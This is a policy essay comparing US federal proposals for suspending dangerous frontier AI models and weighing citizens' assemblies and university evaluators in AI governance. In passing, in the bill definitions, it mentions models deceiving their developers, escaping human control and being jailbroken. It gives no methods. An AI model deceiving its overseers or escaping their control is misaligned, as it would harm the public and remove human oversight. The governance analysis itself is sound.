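Four federal proposals differ in how they would stop a dangerous model. The earliest is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework and hire licensed auditors every six months. They could face fines of up to $1 million per violation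 per day. Published accounts do not mention any power to halt a model.

The draft would also have put a three-year block on state laws about how developers build models. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer advocates rejected the draft within hours. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two software and technology trade groups among the draft's supporters.

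Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft into smaller bills. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the smaller bills had reached the House floor.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) explains the suspension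 procedure.

- The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. It expires after 45 days.
- A final order needs written findings and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
- The developer can demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.
- A developer that disobeys faces fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. Wilful disobedience is a crime.

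This would be much better than the unexplained private letter that Commerce sent Anthropic in June. The emergency power would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce might still use export law for other reasons, such as a fear of foreign espionage.

The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were good enough. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm would apparently pass, because its expected harm is only $10 billion. The test lets gains to the developer's customers offset losses to other people, who may receive few of the benefits.

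Under the bill, the developer would choose its verifier, repeating the main fault of Gujarat's old audit system. The bill offers some protection by requiring the verifier to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. Officials could also order another assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much like the back-checks in the Gujarat trial.

Anthropic has written its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill uses the same thresholds for harm: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. However, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before a model could be suspended, and no other federal agency could suspend the model at all.

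Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, published a much stricter framework on 1 October. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) compares her National AI Charter Act to the licensing of national banks. An AI company worth at least $1 billion would need approval from Congress to operate and have to renew its charter every ten years. Its board would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate. These seats would give some of the people affected by AI a voice inside the company, which none of the other three proposals appears to do.

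| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Apparently nobody, though the developer could face fines | A breach of the Act, such as failing to follow its safety framework |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk, with written findings for a final order |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the request of the Commerce Department | A foreseeable, near-term risk above the harm thresholds, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
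| Jayapal's framework | Federal officials, by refusing approval or ordering a shutdown | For approval, the developer must show in government tests that a high-risk system is safe |

### A dangerous test result one week before release

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue plans to release a model in a week. Its own tests now show that the model can take over the controls of a regional power grid using unpublished methods. An attack could cause several billion dollars of damage. The managers believe their filters will stop criminals from using this ability, and they want to release the model on time. Under the accord alone, the board committee might hear about the test, but the company would make the final decision.

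Under the Great American AI Act, the developer would have to disclose the risks it had assessed and the results before releasing the model. If its safety framework ruled out releasing such a model, going ahead would be a violation. A fine of $1 million a day is less than 2% of this developer's daily revenue, so it might decide to pay. Apparently, nobody would have the power to block the release.

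**Under the FRONTIER Act**, the result depends on whether the verifier finds out in time. If it learns of the test on Tuesday and concludes on Thursday that the risk is imminent, it has 72 hours, until Sunday, to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could issue a provisional order that day, which would take effect as soon as the developer received it.

But the developer might not have to tell anyone about the test before Monday. The bill gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", which means stolen model weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. An alarming result in a controlled test does not count. The developer must publish its risk assessments but can wait until the day of release. It must also send the government summaries of the risks from using its models internally,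 but these are normally due only every three months. The verifier has a right to the records on request, but it would learn of the result in time only if it asked that week.

Anthropic's draft would also give an outside evaluator 72 hours to report an imminent risk. If the evaluator reported on Sunday, government lawyers would have to find a judge that night. Judges can issue temporary orders this quickly, but the judge would have little time to weigh the evaluator's account against the developer's. But the court would protect developers from a Secretary who wants to punish a company for political reasons, a motive some critics suspected in June.

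Under Jayapal's framework, the developer could not release a high-risk system until federal officials approved it. If officials had approved the model before the test, the developer would have a legal duty to prevent the harm, and inspectors could order a shutdown. But a slow approval could leave grid operators exposed, because they might need the same model to find and fix flaws in their systems, as browser makers did with Mythos.

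The most important difference is that, if officials do nothing, the model comes out on Monday under the first three proposals but stays unreleased under Jayapal's. An understaffed agency would therefore let dangerous models through under the first three and delay useful ones under Jayapal's.

A modest amendment to the FRONTIER Act would address most of this problem. It could require a developer to notify Commerce within 72 hours if a test result crosses a danger threshold in the developer's safety framework, and then to wait 14 days before release. Developers might respond by setting their thresholds too high, but the bill already lets Commerce set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

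### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate from January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. Many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills, so the result is not necessarily a mandate for rules on catastrophic risk.

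The election has already affected the FRONTIER Act. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls this "floor preemption" and notes that she had not released the full text. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues, the new version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

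The main obstacle is the President. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report, says Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules because existing powers were adequate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so even if every member voted and every Democrat supported the bill, it would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans want legislation. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, and Senator Ted Cruz were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would require developers to show they were taking reasonable care.

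At the start of December, Congress had enacted none of these proposals. Anthropic's bill was still a private draft, Jayapal's was a framework without legislative text, and the FRONTIER Act would lapse in January unless Congress passed it first.

### Are the companies writing their own rules?

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, thinks the large developers want rules that protect them from competition. Speaking for himself, he told a Washington audience that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for such an important technology.

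The developers reply that they know how their models fail and are asking for laws that would bind them. OpenAI supports the plan by Obernolte and Trahan. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that OpenAI also wants Congress to build on existing state laws, including the relatively strong one in Illinois, which Anthropic supports too. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed mandatory third-party testing in June. His proposal goes considerably further than Responsible Care, whose members initially promised to assess themselves.

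A company risks little, however, by supporting a bill that is unlikely to pass. The industry is also divided over what it wants. CCIA, a technology trade group, argues for a single national standard and estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions.

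The worry about competition seems exaggerated for the FRONTIER Act, because its verification rules mostly burden incumbents. They apply only to developers that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A newcomer that had spent $500 million would not need an auditor or a verifier, although it would have to publish risk reports and disclose serious incidents if it trained a large enough model.

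Anthropic's self-interest is easier to see in its draft's limits on the government, which would make an order like the June directive much harder to issue. Requiring a court order may still be good policy, given how Commerce handled that directive, but the requirement would benefit Anthropic even when the government was right about the danger.

The developers' knowledge is a good reason for Congress to consult them, as Cambridge consulted Biogen before its council voted on new rules. But Anthropic gave Congress its draft privately, so a small competitor or a hospital association cannot easily compare it with the bills that follow. If members of Congress published the drafts companies sent them, outsiders could see which clauses the companies wrote and argue against them before a vote.

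## Citizens' assemblies and universities in decisions on frontier AI

The bills in Congress would mostly let officials, judges or verifiers decide when an AI model is too dangerous, leaving ordinary people little direct say in how much danger to accept. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", as Mackenzie Austin (2026) reports in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*. This is a value judgment, and running an AI company gives nobody special authority to make it for everyone else. Mackenzie Austin adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate testing before release. The developers fund it, and no public regulator oversees it.

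A citizens' assembly would let members of the public make such judgments. Universities could contribute researchers who check developers' claims without working for them.

### How an assembly works

Frazier (2026) observes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls indicate only broadly what people think of different proposals. Members of an assembly study the subject before they answer. Hélène Landemore, a Yale political scientist and leading advocate of assemblies, describes the process in *What If We Fired All the Politicians?*, and it usually goes roughly as follows.

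1. Organisers choose members by lot. Often they invite people at random and then draw from those who accept, balancing the group by characteristics such as age, sex and region.
2. Experts brief the members, ideally from opposing sides. Members receive pay and help with costs such as childcare.
3. The members deliberate with the help of facilitators, typically over a few weekends but sometimes for months.
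4. They send recommendations to whoever convened them.

According to Landemore, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has documented close to 800 such exercises.

A lottery gives every group a fair chance of a seat, but small assemblies can still be unrepresentative. In an assembly of 100, a group making up 1% of the population has a 37% chance of getting no seats. If 55% of the public would support a rule after hearing the evidence, there is about a 13% chance that fewer than half of the assembly's members would.

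Refusals are probably a bigger problem. Suppose half of the population is worried about AI and worried people are twice as likely to accept an invitation. Two-thirds of those who accept will be worried, and balancing the group by age and region may not correct this.

Organisers also control the agenda. *World Citizen Assembly about AI*, a forum post about a planned global assembly, complained that the programme for the assembly's Paris pilot mentioned safety only vaguely.

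### Landemore's global assembly

On 23 September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a global citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) compares the race between developers to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter goes after a hare only if he doubts that the others will stay.

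Suppose a developer assigns a value of 10 to slowing down if all its rivals do too, 0 to slowing down if any of them doesn't, and 6 to racing ahead whatever they do. It should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that all its rivals will too. If it has five rivals and thinks each has an independent 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all five will is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so it races.

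Landemore and Tang conclude that developers and governments need assurance more than coercion. Some of that assurance could come from the independent evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. But the developers engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so their reports may not convince a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly to serve as a witness whom all sides can believe. It would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of AI developers and national governments.

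The argument depends on what the players want. Mackenzie Austin quotes an official at the Federal Trade Commission as saying, "We need to win this SI race absolutely", where SI stands for super intelligence. A government that values winning alone at 12 and a mutual slowdown at 10 will race even if it is certain that its rival would slow down, so assurance does not help. An assembly might still persuade voters that winning is worth less than their government thinks, but this would be slower and less certain.

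Making the assembly credible to everyone would also be hard. If its 1,000 members were drawn in proportion to population, roughly 350 would come from China and India combined and about 40 from the United States. This reflects where the people at risk live, but the US government would be unlikely to let such a body set limits for American companies. Members from authoritarian countries might also be afraid to contradict their governments. An important advantage of the lottery is that no company or government picks the members.

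In August Landemore had published a broader plan with three stages, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

1. AI companies would use their own models to consult people around the world and produce a draft statement within months of what AI should and should never do. Results could be broken down by region, so that disagreements stayed visible.
2. People would then discuss the draft with each other online, helped by AI facilitators.
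3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a final global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. The United Nations would convene it.

The first stage relies on the companies because nobody else has their reach. OpenAI reported more than a billion monthly users in June. But this reliance is hard to reconcile with the independence that the September proposal requires, and Landemore acknowledges that the models are not neutral. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. One solution would be for an outside body to write the questions, keep the raw answers and have people check the summaries, while the companies only delivered the questions.

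The resulting text would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which campaigners and governments invoke even though no court can enforce it. She also expects that countries refusing to take part would lose access to joint research and chip supplies. That threat might work on a small country, but it is much weaker against the United States, home to Nvidia and most of the leading developers.

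### Frazier's council of 100

Frazier (2026), who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, proposes a narrower plan in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*. Citizens would choose "constitutions", the documents that set out the values and rules a developer trains its model to follow.

The council would consist of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing. It would choose three constitutions from a pool submitted by developers, research organisations, and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. CAISI, the federal testing body, would evaluate how models trained under each constitution behaved, but would have no vote. The choices would stand for two years unless CAISI reconvened the council because capabilities had changed.

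Developers could ignore the council, but they would then be ineligible for federal contracts that required a chosen constitution. This is more practical than a global assembly because the government can decide what it buys without regulating anyone else. Frazier expects few developers to give up that business. However, Anthropic refused to loosen its contract terms in February though it risked losing its federal customers, so a developer with strong views might also refuse.

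Under the plan, experts from government and industry would compile the briefing, and CAISI depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. Critics of the industry should help write it too, to make it more balanced. The council's remit is also limited, because a constitution governs how a model behaves, not who may use a restricted cyber tool or how well the developer protects the model from theft.

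### What became of earlier trials

AI companies have already paid for several exercises in public consultation. The figures below come from Landemore, who advised OpenAI on its programme.

| Exercise | Scale | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum on bullying in virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Showed that large online deliberation was feasible |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | A test model that was less biased in some areas |
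| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | 10 teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Prototypes that OpenAI never developed at anything like its full reach |
| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | Over 1,000 people each time | Considered opinions on matters such as data retention |
| Anthropic's AI-led interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Views on how people use AI and what they hope for from it |

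The exercises before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, because the models have changed so much. The 2025 interviews included many more people, but participants talked to an AI and did not deliberate with each other. The sample also included only people who already used Claude, so interviewing more users would not show what people who avoid AI think.

Anthropic's 2023 experiment is the best evidence that public input can improve a model. But a small internal team, with help from a few outside experts and the model itself, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. According to Landemore, the public had no part in it. None of these exercises is known to have stopped or delayed the release of a model.

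The newest efforts are at an early stage. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to include community assemblies in international AI governance, was still designing its assemblies in September 2026.

### Four objections

Whether laypeople know enough to decide depends on the question. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post from August 2026, argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk society should accept and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident. For emergencies, it suggests that assemblies could set limits in advance on what officials may do.

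An assembly could not easily have judged in June whether the jailbreak that Amazon found in Fable 5 was dangerous, but it could have decided beforehand what kind of evidence should justify suspending a model and how soon officials must publish their reasons. The Cambridge board of 1976 suggests that laypeople can do such work well if they have time to question experts.

**Assemblies are slow.** The Cambridge board took about four months, during which the most contentious research was on hold. An assembly that started work on Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and took as long would have finished two months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Assemblies should therefore consider lasting questions, such as which capabilities should make a model's release require public approval.

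DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies, argues in *AI governance* that deliberation may be a way to intentionally slow things down just enough to reach legitimate and safe decisions. This argument holds only if developers wait for the assembly to decide. Cambridge's city council could make the universities wait, but nobody has yet given an AI assembly that power.

A citizens' assembly of 100 members of the public should not receive instructions for attacking a power grid, and most questions about acceptable risk do not require them. Members need to know that a model can disable a grid, how likely its safeguards are to fail, and how many people would lose power. A summary could tell them this, but they would have to trust whoever prepared it. The Atomic Energy Commission withheld awkward test results even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, so a summary from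 the developer alone would not be enough. Members should be able to question independent evaluators in private, and the evaluators should tell them what kinds of information they are withholding.

The companies' record gives a good deal of support to the objection that sponsors ignore the result. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* summarises similar experience with online consultations in the United States and Singapore. Platforms there could attract participants without giving them real influence if no institution had committed to act.

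One solution is to bind an assembly's sponsor in advance. For example, a law could require the Secretary of Commerce to accept the assembly's recommendations within 60 days or publish reasons for rejecting them. Democracy Without Borders has published a more radical idea, which is to replace OpenAI's appointed board members with a worldwide citizens' assembly, or to add such an assembly to the board.

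Giving assemblies more power creates another difficulty, because voters cannot remove members they never elected. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* accuses Landemore of trying to rescue democracy by "wringing the democracy out of it". This criticism targets her wider case for replacing elected politicians and has much less force against an assembly that advises a legislature. Requiring elected officials to respond to an assembly's advice seems the best compromise, since they would still decide but could not quietly ignore it.

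### What universities can offer

An assembly needs facts that do not come only from the developers, and universities are a natural source. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to handle AI safeguards. Academics also produced much of the best evidence on self-regulation, including the studies of Responsible Care and the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

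University researchers' careers depend on publishing results that others can challenge, whereas a company may keep an embarrassing test result private and an agency may classify it. Finlay (2026) makes a similar case for open science in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*. She describes the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, which all 193 member states established. The panel has 40 researchers from different disciplines and regions and published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, but it can only inform governments.

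Tenure also lets a professor criticise a developer without fearing dismissal, whereas a private auditor who did so might lose the contract. But it does not guarantee the professor access to the developer's next model.

Universities can also train the auditors that new laws will require. If a two-year master's programme admits its first students in September 2027, they will graduate in mid-2029, more than a year after the Illinois audits begin. Short courses for people who already work in computer security could supply some auditors sooner.

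Academics are not a substitute for the public. When AI executives briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026, the only other speaker besides member states' representatives was Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* points out that nobody from civil society spoke. Bengio could explain the risks, but he had no mandate to decide how much risk other people should bear.

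### Computing power, staff and money

Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The figures come from an opinion essay, so they are best treated as approximate. The PhD figure may also overstate the loss to public oversight, since the private sector includes firms that audit AI developers. But Hatheway adds that most people able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them, which is a more serious problem.

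Universities' lack of computing power limits some kinds of research more than others. Training a frontier model is far beyond a university's budget, but testing can be affordable. At the prices Anthropic set for Mythos Preview, a simulated attack that used two million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would cost $75 ($50 for input and $25 for output). A study with 1,000 such attacks would cost $75,000, which a research grant could cover. Studying how a model works internally is harder, because researchers need the model itself and the hardware to run it.

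Many academics get their computing power through partnerships with companies, and Hatheway warns that this influences which questions they ask. A researcher who relies on a developer for next year's computing time has a reason to avoid studying that developer's worst failures. Universities also have their own interests, as Harvard and MIT did when Cambridge debated their laboratories.

Hatheway proposes a network of independent institutes at universities or non-profits, with their own computing resources and stable funding from governments and philanthropists. They would test models before and after release and publish their methods and results. She suggests redirecting some existing technology subsidies to pay for this. Finlay cites CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, as proof that countries can share expensive scientific equipment for decades. CERN is an encouraging precedent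 for funding the institutes but a weaker one for access, because physicists don't need a company's permission to study particles, while the institutes may need it to study models.

### Access to restricted models

It is not publicly known whether any academics used the restricted Mythos models in 2026. No university was among Project Glasswing's named launch partners, and Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* mentions none in the June expansion. Anthropic's emphasis on how many people an attack could affect would exclude most university departments. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* calls Glasswing a research programme, but the participants it names are companies. Some of the unnamed members may still have been universities.

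Academics gained a clearer route to access in October, when Anthropic opened its programme to applications, presumably including those from universities. This should help researchers who want to analyse malware, but it is less suitable for those who want to show that Anthropic vets its customers badly, because Anthropic would decide whether to admit them and could later withdraw their access. A neutral third party could decide on academic applications instead, as IBBIS does for the sensitive data from Microsoft's study of DNA screening.

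A developer might close the accounts of researchers who test its publicly available models, or sue them for breaking its terms of use. A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from such consequences if they meet certain conditions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supports safe harbours for outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. The report, which Governor Newsom asked three senior scholars to prepare, takes no position on any particular bill.

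The state audit laws of 2026 deal mainly with auditors that developers hire or the state designates. They do not seem designed to protect academics who test a model without the developer's invitation, so the safe harbour for them apparently remains a proposal.

A reasonable law could protect researchers who stay away from other people's data, report flaws privately and give the developer 90 days to respond before they publish. It would also need to let developers withhold protection from anyone who published a working attack. Under such a law, a professor could safely look for jailbreaks in Fable 5, which is open to the public, but would still need Anthropic's permission to test Mythos 5.
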